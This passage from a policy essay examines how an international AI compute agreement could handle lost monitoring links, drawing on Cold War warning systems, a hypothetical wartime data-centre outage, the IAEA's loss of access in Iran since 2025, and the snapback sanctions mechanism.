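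A deliberate cut seems somewhat more likely to me, but it doesn't imply a nuclear test. The treaty bans nuclear explosions, and Russia could have had a good military reason to hide a missile accident that didn't violate it. Similarly, a government could cut an AI inspectorate's monitoring after an accident in a secret but permitted military project. If the inspectorate inferred a forbidden training run, it would be wrong, even though the cut was deliberate.

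Late data would settle such a case only if the inspectorate knew that nobody had altered them. The monitoring device can provide that assurance by signing and numbering each record before the host can access it.

### Arrangements to make beforehand

The alerts and outages suggest a procedure for AI monitoring. Much of it has to be in place before a link fails.

A large data centre should have at least two links to the inspectorate, such as a buried cable and a satellite terminal with its own battery. Someone has to trace both from end to end, because contracts with two phone companies may still lead to the same exchange. The links into the inspectorate's own building should be traced too, since the fault in 1961 was on the receiving side. A single accident can still affect routes that are well separated. Phillips describes how NORAD in January 1968 could check on Thule by direct radio, through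 a bomb alarm, and through a B-52 flying nearby. That month the B-52 caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, all three checks would have indicated an attack on Thule.

**Regular status messages.** When a device that reports only trouble is silent, inspectors can't tell whether it is still working. Each device should send a short signed message at fixed intervals, even if nothing has happened. Hourly messages would be too infrequent for a site with 100,000 chips, where the MIRI draft's limit permits a gap of only 42 minutes. If a device sends a message every minute, 1% of messages fail at random, and the inspectorate records a loss after three consecutive failures, each link will produce a false alarm about once every two years. Real failures come in clusters, so the true rate would be higher, particularly in a war, but a second link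 would prevent many of these false alarms.

The American bomb alarm was designed to distinguish a broken sensor from one destroyed by a nuclear explosion. It went into operation on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the radar stations at Thule and Clear, according to a NORAD historical summary. Its displays showed green when all was well, yellow when a sensor was broken or out of contact, and red when a sensor detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, according to Phillips. The sensor was meant to send the red signal before the blast destroyed it.

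During the November 1965 power failure in the north-eastern United States, the affected alarms should all have turned yellow. Two of them, in different cities, turned red because of circuit errors, and the command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though the military apparently did not. Separate signals are therefore worth having, but somebody needs to test them by cutting the power.

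A monitoring device in a data centre could likewise distinguish between lost mains power, a failed cable and an opened case, so its last message before going silent would be a clue to the cause. A cheating operator could imitate a power cut by switching off the mains, but would need another supply to keep the chips running, and generators are hard to hide. A real power failure is also less worrying for AI than for nuclear material, because it stops the computing along with the monitoring, whereas uranium can still go missing during an outage.

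**Local storage.** Zaporizhzhia's servers stored their records during the thirteen-day gap, so the data was delayed but not lost. An AI monitor would need little space. If a tap records one 32-byte fingerprint per second on each of 10,000 cables, a day's records take up about 28 gigabytes, and a month's would fit on a single ordinary drive. Grossi's doubts in March 2022 suggest also publishing a minimum capacity and adding a battery that keeps the recorder running if mains power fails. Stored records can later show that a state complied, but a cheating state could still finish a short run before anyone reads them.

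### After a link goes dead

The accident agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971 is a precedent for a duty to explain at once. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to notify the other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. For urgent messages they would mainly use the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The agreement required no proof, but was meant to ensure that each side heard the other's explanation before settling on its own.

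A quick explanation also commits the host to claims that others can test, such as the time and place of a missile strike. In a war, the host may not want its enemy to know what a missile hit, so it should be able to give the details to the inspectorate in confidence. Drafters could also ask the attacker to tell the inspectorate, after the fact, roughly where and when it struck near a monitored site. The attacker knows things about the damage that nobody else does, and it may also be the party most eager to call the silence a breakout.

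A host that wants to cheat could use a repair to swap a sealed device for a doctored one. If the host's staff do the repair, they should film it and use sealed spares that the inspectorate has stored in the country. Otherwise, technicians from states outside the conflict should do it, as the IAEA's own technicians did at Chornobyl. They can also examine the break for signs of its cause, since a blast, a digger and a saw damage a cable differently. But the IAEA took two months to reach Chornobyl and more than six to reach Zaporizhzhia, so the rules need to work without a visit.

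The inspectorate could keep its own log of power failures, cable faults and reported attacks, and compare each loss of access to a data centre with it. Solar forecasters made a similar check for the warning radars in 1967. The inspectorate could also check whether other connections nearby are working. The cause is probably regional if every phone in the province is dead, and probably local if only the monitoring link has failed and the bank across the road is online.

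Suppose, again with invented percentages, that in the wartime example a dead link by itself makes a breakout 4% likely, and that the neighbours also go down in 90% of innocent losses but only 20% of deliberate cuts. The chance of a breakout then falls to about 1% if the neighbours are dark and rises to 25% if they are still online. The check takes almost no effort, and anyone with access to internet traffic data can repeat it. However, a government could make a deliberate cut look innocent by shutting off a whole province's internet, though it would have to cut off its own citizens and probably its own army.

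The log can also rule out causes. Ray writes that in October 1960 the rising moon set off NORAD's highest alarm, but the staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no missile impacts. Similarly, a claimed missile strike on a substation should leave the town dark, other customers without power and damage visible in satellite images.

### One night in a regional war

In this example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips is in a port city of a state at war with its neighbour. The model clause is in force with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives the host about seven hours to restore access, admit inspectors or verifiably switch off. The site has a cable link and a satellite terminal, and each sends a message every minute. At 2 a.m. both stop. The middle column assumes that all the chips are working on a forbidden run.

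| Time since the last message | Most the chips could have done | What the inspectorate learns and does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Both links are silent. The last messages reported a loss of mains power. The duty officer records the loss and calls the host. |
| 15 minutes | 4 × 10²¹ | News agencies report missiles hitting the port. Phones in the province are dead, but a monitored site in the capital is sending normally. |
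| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²² | The host reports a hit on a substation. It says generators are powering 2,000 chips for hospitals and that the rest are off. |
| 3 hours | 4 × 10²² | A heat-sensing satellite finds the cooling units on the roof much cooler than usual. |
| 5 hours | 7 × 10²² | Staff connect a sealed spare terminal. The stored records start to arrive. |
| 7 hours | 1 × 10²³ | The deadline passes. If the spare terminal had not worked, the host would have had to switch off the remaining chips, or face the presumption. |

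For the first hour, the inspectorate can't tell whether a missile strike cut its access or a cheating state cut it during the strike, because the strike is real in both cases. A state planning a breakout might even wait for a strike, so the early checks should affect how alarmed the other parties are without pausing the deadline that the loss of access triggered.

The inspectorate can test the host's report against the site's heat and fuel use. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 at full load need at least 7 megawatts before cooling. Nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat, so a cool roof is good evidence that most of the chips are idle, though cloud could hide the roof. Generators supplying that much power for a day would burn roughly 45,000 litres of diesel, more than a typical road tanker holds. A small group of chips might still be doing forbidden work, but 2,000 chips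 would need about two weeks to reach the limit.

The satellite terminal's failure is harder to explain, since it had its own battery and should have survived a power failure. The explosion may have knocked over the dish, or somebody may have unplugged the terminal. The terminal's stored records help show which happened, because they include when the antenna lost the signal and whether anyone opened the case. If the log shows an antenna fault at 2 a.m. and a closed case, and the numbered fingerprints from the network taps continue without a gap, the inspectorate can reconstruct the five hours it missed.

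Three days later a neutral team reaches the port. It examines the dish and the cable exchange, replaces the seals and checks the chips' serial numbers against the register.

The same loss of contact would be more worrying if the neighbours' internet stayed up, the host called after six hours instead of one, and a satellite showed the roof as hot as on a working day although the host said the chips were off. The hot roof matters most because war damage would not explain the mismatch between the satellite reading and the host's statement. A frightened official in a bombed city may call late, and a single link may fail by chance.

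## Iran since June 2025, where war halted inspections

Inspectors had still not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites in early December 2026, almost eighteen months after the first strikes, whereas a neutral team in the port-city example reaches the damaged site within three days. Israel and the United States attacked the sites, the IAEA withdrew its staff, and Iran then refused to let them back in. Governments still argue over which of those acts caused the agency to lose access.

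### From the first strikes to the second war

The agency's knowledge of Iran's nuclear program was incomplete before the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped letting inspectors into the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also stopped applying its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. But inspectors were still working at declared nuclear sites almost daily in early 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

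The agency had also spent years asking about uranium traces that its inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on these questions. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. The agency asked to see the plant immediately, and Iran agreed.

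Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cancelled a planned visit to Isfahan, stopped all inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran asked the inspectors to leave, but the agency's account is the better source because it gives dates, and Iran's own ambassador bases his argument on the agency having left first. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. As in Iraq in 1998, the inspectors left because of bombing, and the host government then kept them out.

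Iran let inspectors back into some facilities. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in October and November they carried out ten inspections and design checks there and at four facilities in Tehran. Iran cancelled a September access deal on 20 November but kept opening undamaged sites. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

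In early February the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. When it asked to check the tunnels, Iran answered that they had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and that normal inspections were untenable. The agency described the traffic in a confidential report on 27 February. Reuters obtained the report the same day, and Dawn carried the Reuters story as *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) also covered the report, describing regular and unexplained activity at the bombed plants.

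On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week.

### The referral to the Security Council

The second war stopped inspections everywhere. Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr again on 1–3 June, and a week later the Board told it to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution* gives the vote as 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. Washington and Tehran signed an interim deal later that month. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the deal required access for his inspectors, while Tehran said key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran's ambassador in Vienna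 said American attacks resumed about three weeks after the signing.

On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 in favour and 3 against (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

Formally, the referral followed from the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which rested on the undeclared sites and predated the war, and was not a penalty for shutting out inspectors. The agency's statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the referral, said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had postponed this report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026. Almost fifteen months passed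 between the finding and the report, compared with 47 days between North Korea's expulsion order and its referral in 2003.

The closed sites did affect the timing. The four governments argued that waiting longer would achieve nothing, because Iran had provided no access to any facility over the summer. The resolution also cited the June 2026 demand about the uranium stocks. But the Board would have had the same duty to report even if Iran had readmitted every inspector in August. The case is therefore not a precedent for sending a state to the Security Council over loss of access alone.

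Inspectors visited Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He sent member states another restricted report on 13 November. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

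### What the inspectors can no longer see

| What | Early June 2025 | By late February 2026 | Since 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bombed facilities that held nuclear material | Open | No visits | No visits |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June | No visits | No visits |
| Bushehr power plant | Open | Visited | Visited in June and September |
| Nine other undamaged facilities | Open | Each visited at least once | No visits |
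| Centrifuge workshops | Closed since 2021 | Closed | Closed |

The most important loss is the ability to verify Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. By its yardstick, this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes the 60% stockpile as likely to have survived the 2025 strikes.

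The agency knows even less about the new plant at Isfahan. It does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it has ever operated or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran has said only that attackers hit it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it inside the mountain tunnels at Isfahan.

The only site still open to inspectors, Bushehr, is the least useful for this purpose. It burns Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), so finding no problems there tells inspectors almost nothing about the 60% stockpile. JNS also reports that inspectors have been in Iran only once since June 2025, but the IAEA's dated list of visits contradicts this.

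### What "not able to conclude" means

In the November report, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material", meaning that it could not rule out diversion.

If inspectors could reach the stockpile and count all 440.9 kg, they could conclude that Iran had diverted none of it. If they counted 300 kg and Iran could not account for the rest, they would have evidence of diversion. Grossi's statement reports that they have not been able to count it, which would be equally true if every container lay under rubble or if Iran had moved them all to a secret workshop. Someone who has already raised their estimate of the chance of a breakout because Iran closed the sites should not raise it again because of his statement, since it reflects the same loss of access.

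The same caution applies to Iran's usual reply. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the Board that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material. That is real evidence in Iran's favour for the years when the agency regularly inspected declared sites. It is worth very little for the period since June 2025, because the agency could not have seen a diversion from the bombed sites.

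The Board had used nearly the same words on 12 June 2025, when it found the agency "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". Inspectors were then still visiting Iran's declared sites, and the doubt concerned old traces at undeclared ones. By November 2026 it concerned ten weapons' worth of uranium that the agency had once counted and verified. A reader who compared only the wording would miss this change. The term "non-compliance" poses a related problem. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that it appears in neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements, which leaves people free to misrepresent what such a finding means.

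An AI inspectorate could avoid some of this by publishing separate statements on whether it was able to check and whether anything it checked was missing.

### Who is responsible for the gap

The four Western governments hold Iran responsible. At the Board's November meeting they accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). They acknowledge that safety concerns had affected inspections, but say the agency has repeatedly made clear that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out, and that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). The European Union took the same position in September and added that Iran had no credible civilian reason for so much highly enriched uranium (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026)).

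Iran blames the attackers for the halt in inspections. Najafi told the Board that continuing military operations made safe access "materially impossible" and that the agency itself had stopped inspecting for the same reason. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which unforeseen events can sometimes justify suspending an obligation. But he also insisted that Iran had not suspended anything, which is hard to reconcile with his use of those articles or with the law of July 2025.

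Inspectors face real danger. In the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Even if no technical obstacle remains, as claimed, a tunnel could be bombed while an inspector is inside. Yet inspectors have worked at Bushehr during the war, although Iran reported four attacks on that site in March and April and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor.

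Danger at the sites also doesn't explain why Iran has not filed the required paperwork. Its safeguards agreement requires a prompt written report on damaged facilities and their nuclear material, which Iran could write without admitting inspectors. In February the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design documents at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not take up the offer. Ukraine reported its loss of control at Chornobyl a day after Russian troops arrived. The comparison is a little unfair to Iran, because Russia already held Chornobyl and learned nothing from Ukraine's report, whereas Iran would have to disclose what had survived.

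Russia and China explained their no votes in a joint statement with Iran (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna's *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026)). They called the finding of June 2025 politically motivated and said it had paved the way for the attacks. They objected that the September resolution never mentioned the attacks, which they considered the root cause. They also denied that the referral had a legal basis and that the UN sanctions resolutions reinstated in 2025 were still in force. The omission was a real weakness in a resolution that one of the attacking states had sponsored. Their legal objection to the referral is weaker unless one also rejects the finding, because the statute requires a report after a finding.

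The pattern of closures does not settle why Iran shut inspectors out. Until February 2026, Iran opened nearly every undamaged facility and no damaged one, as we would expect if the bombing caused the closures. But the attackers had chosen the sites with the most sensitive material, and a government planning a bomb would also want to keep those sites closed. Suppose, with invented percentages again, that such a government would shut inspectors out of these sites 95% of the time, and a frightened but compliant one 80% of the time. The closures would then raise a 20% estimate of a breakout to only about 23%.

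Iran's conditions for reopening are slightly more useful evidence of its motives. In February it told the agency that removing the threats would make further cooperation possible, and in September it asked for guarantees against new attacks. Both conditions clearly relate to the safety of inspectors and sites. Its later demand that the agency condemn the strikes would not make anyone safer, so it looks more like leverage, as Russia's conditions over Ukraine did under New START.

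### The fear that inspections guide strikes

Iran's other explanation is that its enemies will use whatever it shows inspectors. The timing of the attacks makes this fear understandable. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the second war began on 28 February 2026, the day after the agency drew attention to Isfahan. Iran has accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, according to The Business Times.

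The dates alone do not show that inspectors' data was used to choose the targets. A twelve-day air campaign would have been planned well in advance, and the vehicle traffic at Isfahan was visible in images that anyone could buy. The agency did not know the location of the new plant, so it could not have disclosed it. The agency's findings may have mattered more as justification for the campaign than as intelligence.

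A new inspection could be more dangerous to Iran than the earlier ones because it would reveal what the bombs missed. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said on 15 November that the agency probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked, La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reported. He misjudged the agency's purpose, but an inspection would produce that information anyway. In November 2025 the Board had asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. The United States has a seat on the Board, so if inspectors found the stockpile, the next quarterly report would give it something close to a target list. Events on 27 February suggest that reporters would have the report by evening.

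The United States has added to Iran's suspicion by offering a reward of 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied in a letter on 12 November that his inspectors would make efforts to protect confidential information. Iran has some reason to want a stronger assurance, since the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. At the Board's November meeting, Najafi said that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded details of its sites (Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*).

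Iran may be hiding its uranium to protect it from another air strike, but secrecy is poor protection because it may make a strike more likely. President Trump has long said that the purpose of the war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, and an uncounted stockpile gives him a reason to continue it.

No AI agreement has faced this problem, but one could. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so an enemy would learn little from a register of their addresses. It would learn more from a list of which halls hold the newest chips and where the power comes in. If a government moved its chips to a safer place after an attack, the inspectorate would need the new address, and location signals from the chips would supply it automatically.

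The MIRI draft would be especially exposed to war because it places American and Chinese inspectors on site. If the two countries fought, each would have the other's officials in its buildings and the other's data on its servers. A safer rule would hand inspections to neutral staff once fighting starts. The inspectorate would keep addresses and damage details to itself, and tell states at war with the host only whether it could account for the chips. The host would still have to trust the inspectorate's staff, as Grossi was trying to assure Iran it could.

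### Rebuilding a record after bombing

After the strikes, inspectors no longer had a reliable count to check the uranium against, since some containers may have been buried, some may have leaked and Iran may have moved others. If inspectors found 380 kg, the other 61 kg, more than one weapon's worth by the agency's measure, could be scattered in a collapsed hall or hidden in a laboratory. The agency therefore wants Iran's own report first, so the new record will begin with the suspected state's account.

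The same would happen with chips. If a missile hit a hall of 10,000 H100s and the owner said that 3,000 had burned, inspectors with no wreckage to examine could not verify the claim. Three thousand working chips at a hidden site could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days. The draft's rule that broken chips count as working until certified as destroyed is sensible in peacetime, but after an air raid it would let the attacker accuse its victim of hiding chips that the raid had destroyed.

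Drafters could add a separate category for chips that inspectors cannot check because of an attack. These chips would stay on the register, and their owner would have to keep the debris so that inspectors could search it for serial numbers, but the chips would not by themselves support a presumption of breach. A copy of the register and of the latest monitoring records should also be stored in another country before any war begins.

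The Isfahan plant shows what happens when inspectors never make a first count. The current version of a rule called Code 3.1 requires states to give the IAEA early design information once they decide to build a nuclear facility. The older version required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the current version in 2021, and the IAEA says Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comparable safeguards agreement that does not apply it. If inspectors had known the plant's address and layout during construction, they could at least have looked for it in satellite images after the strikes. An AI agreement could likewise require states to declare a data centre when they decide to build it, and inspectors could register the chips as they are installed.

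### Seventeen months without a count

The agency aims to detect a diversion of this kind of uranium within a month. It told Iran as early as July 2025 that a check was overdue, and by the report of 13 November 2026, 17 months had passed since the last one.

A gap that long would be worse for AI in one respect, because unmonitored chips could keep training models, whereas uranium stored in a tunnel does not increase. Over those 17 months, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 180 times the draft's limit. Readmitting the inspectors would not undo the training, and copies of the resulting model could be anywhere.

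Outside monitoring would reduce doubt about a bombed data centre, since a hall without power or cooling can't be used to train models. It has also reduced doubt in Iran. In late October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had identified no activity to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. That reassurance is limited, because eight months earlier the agency had said it could not confirm the purpose of the activity it saw at Natanz and Fordow. Satellites can show that Iran has not rebuilt an enrichment hall at a known site, but not whether the containers are still in the tunnels. A few thousand chips moved by lorry would be as hard to track.

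## Choosing the response and the way back

The model clause sets out when the other parties may presume a breach, but not how they should respond. The IAEA's Board has a similar problem with Iran. When it reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) described the move as largely symbolic, because China and Russia could veto any sanctions. If an AI agreement included only the presumption, its parties would have to argue about a response while the unmonitored chips kept running.

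### Seven responses

| Response | Speed | Can the parties undo it? | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Minutes to hours | Nothing to undo | Very little |
| Challenge inspection | A day or more | Partly; inspectors can't forget what they saw | Exposed secrets |
| Matching suspension of data | Immediate | Yes, if both sides keep their records | Both sides know less about each other |
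| Chips powered down | Minutes, once the host agrees | Yes | Lost work, which may include a hospital's or an army's |
| Sanctions | Weeks to impose, often years to work | Yes, but lost trade doesn't come back | Hardship for people who had no say |
| Release of the other side from its limits | Immediate in law; days or weeks to train a model | No, since copies of the model can survive anywhere | The response starts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent |
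| Sabotage or attack | Minutes to days, once prepared | No | Deaths, retaliation and possibly war |

Asking questions is easy enough to do after every loss of access. Challenge inspections burden the host more, and Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 a year on any one party's territory. If every loss led to an inspection, a country whose links failed weekly would reach that limit by late May.

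The United States answered Russia's suspension of New START with a matching one, which did not restore access. In an AI agreement, a matching suspension would also leave two countries' chips unobserved instead of one. The responding state could keep sending its own telemetry and withhold something that the suspected state values but the inspectorate doesn't need, such as shared research.

Powering down the chips stops the computing itself and is cheap. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 of them are worth about $310 million. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $210,000 of their value, not counting what their users lose. But the host has to agree to the shutdown, unless the hardware can power down without the host's consent.

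Unlike sanctions, releasing the other parties from their limits punishes nobody. But if the alarm is false, they could train a forbidden model in response to a violation that never happened. A more careful clause would release them in stages, allowing them first to gather chips and data, and to start training only after further notice.

If the MIRI draft's Executive Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft does not match any of these responses to a particular kind of violation.

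### How sure the parties have to be

A response is worth making if

chance of a breakout ÷ chance of no breakout > harm done if the alarm is false ÷ harm prevented if it is true

Suppose, in invented units, that a breakout would do 1,000 units of harm. Powering down the chips would prevent 900 of them and do 10 units of harm if the alarm is false, so it is worth doing once the chance of a breakout exceeds about 1%. Sanctions work slowly, so suppose they would prevent 100 units and do 50 if the alarm is false. They are worth imposing only if the chance is above about 33%. An attack might prevent 500, since copies of the model could survive it, but if the alarm is false it would do 10,000 units of harm to and through an innocent state. It is worth launching only if the chance is above about 95%.

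In the earlier examples, the probability of a breakout after a cut in access was about 4% in wartime, which would justify a power-down but nothing harsher. In peacetime it was about 50%, which would justify sanctions as well. No example reached 95%, even when the state also failed to clear itself.

People who think superintelligence could end humanity will reject the figure of 1,000 as too low. If a breakout is a hundred times worse than that, and all else is equal, the threshold for attacking falls to a 17% chance that the state is breaking out. About five out of six attacks made at that threshold would hit an innocent state. Much of the disagreement about using force is about how bad a breakout would be, which no inspection regime can settle.

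### Automatic and discretionary responses

An automatic response follows from the trigger without anyone deciding on it. A government planning a breakout can work out the consequences in advance, and no ally can block the response or talk the others out of it. But an automatic rule can't make an exception when an earthquake cuts off access, and anyone who can set off the trigger can set off the response, including a third country whose ship cuts a monitoring cable with its anchor.

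A discretionary response can take every circumstance into account, but it may never come. The Security Council took no action when North Korea expelled inspectors. By the calculation above, a power-down can safely be automatic, because a mistake does little harm and ends when the link comes back, but the use of force can't. Sanctions fall in between, and the 2015 Iran deal restored them automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

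### How the Iran deal got round the veto

A Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council passed six resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted limits and monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. Some of the negotiators worried that if Iran cheated, the Council would not have the votes to punish it again.

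Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains how Resolution 2231 dealt with this. It cancelled the six old resolutions, on a condition that worked as follows:

1. Any state that had joined the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance".
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a new resolution keeping the relief.
3. If it passed none, the six old resolutions came back into force.

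The Council would therefore vote on keeping the relief rather than on restoring the sanctions. France could give notice and then veto any attempt to keep the relief, while a Russian veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. People called this mechanism "snapback". A state that had given notice could also withdraw it within the 30 days, so the threat could lead to a settlement without the sanctions returning.

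Galbraith breaks such a trigger into three parts: who can set it off, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to work. She thinks the Iranian trigger protected against arbitrary use "with little room to spare", since one state's belief was enough to set it off. She recommends a higher bar in most future cases, and the model clause sets a higher bar by leaving the declaration to the head of the inspectorate. The waiting time would also have to be shorter, because 100,000 unmonitored H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

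### Snapback in 2025 and the end of the Cairo deal

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), their letter cited Iran's cuts to monitoring alongside a uranium stockpile over 40 times the agreed limit and the several hundred kilograms of 60% material unaccounted for since the June strikes. The three countries offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

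On 9 September Iran and the IAEA reached an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. They did not publish the text and described it differently. Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of inspection procedures. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the nature of the access still had to be discussed (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The arrangement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out. The Europeans did not think it was enough.

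The Council voted twice on keeping the sanctions relief, first on 18 or 19 September (Security Council Report and Davenport give different dates) and then on 26 September, on a Chinese and Russian draft for a six-month extension. Each draft got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A draft needs nine votes in favour to pass, so no veto was needed. The earlier sanctions resolutions returned on 28 September. They ban uranium enrichment, restrict ballistic missile work and bring back an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

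Araghchi had warned that snapback would nullify the Cairo deal (Nuclear Engineering International), and on 5 October he called the deal "no longer valid" (TRT World's *Cairo deal with IAEA ‘no longer valid’ after UN snapback sanctions* (2025)). Iran formally ended the deal in November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution pressing for access. Araghchi said the United States and the three European governments had "killed" it (Iran International's *West ‘killed’ Cairo nuclear accord, Iran foreign minister says* (2025)).

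The order of events supports him, but according to the Arms Control Association, the agency reported on 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to implement the deal. Iran had nineteen days between the signing in Cairo and the return of the sanctions. It could have begun with the report on its uranium that the deal reportedly required, which needed no inspector on site. Snapback probably removed any reason Iran had to try, without destroying anything that was working.

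The Europeans also lost their main means of pressure when they used snapback. They had reason to act quickly because the right to snap back sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. A right to respond that is about to expire encourages its holders to use it while they can, whatever the accused state is offering. In an AI agreement, rights to respond should last as long as the limits they protect.

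China, Russia and Iran have never accepted that the sanctions returned. Britain told the Council that the process was complete and the six resolutions were back in force, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of the meeting. In another United Nations transcript, Russia says that Resolution 2231 simply expired. The two sides also disagree about whether the committee and expert panel that supervised the old sanctions exist again, according to Security Council Report (2025). Snapback formally restored the sanctions without a vote, but it could not make Russia or China enforce them by searching cargo or freezing accounts.

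### Goldschmidt's case for agreeing beforehand

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspection work when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, thinks the Security Council should agree on its response before any state is accused. *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2007) proposes a binding resolution that would name no country and would apply to any state the IAEA reported for non-compliance. The state would have to suspend enrichment and similar sensitive work for a fixed period, though its power plants could keep running. If the IAEA asked, the Council would give it stronger inspection powers, including prompt access to people, places and original documents. Suppliers would send the state nuclear material only under safeguards that would continue if it withdrew from the treaty.

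He wanted another resolution to cover states that withdraw from the treaty after the agency has found them in non-compliance. The Council would treat such a withdrawal as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to give up equipment and material it had obtained as a treaty member.

Goldschmidt argues that, to deter cheating, governments should know that its consequences are unavoidable, "and not simply possible". He also argues that a mild standard response makes it easier to report a state. In 2003, when many governments feared that reporting Iran would lead straight to sanctions, France, Germany and Britain agreed to delay a report in exchange for a voluntary suspension of enrichment. He thinks they would have had no reason to delay if everyone had known that a report meant only a mandatory suspension.

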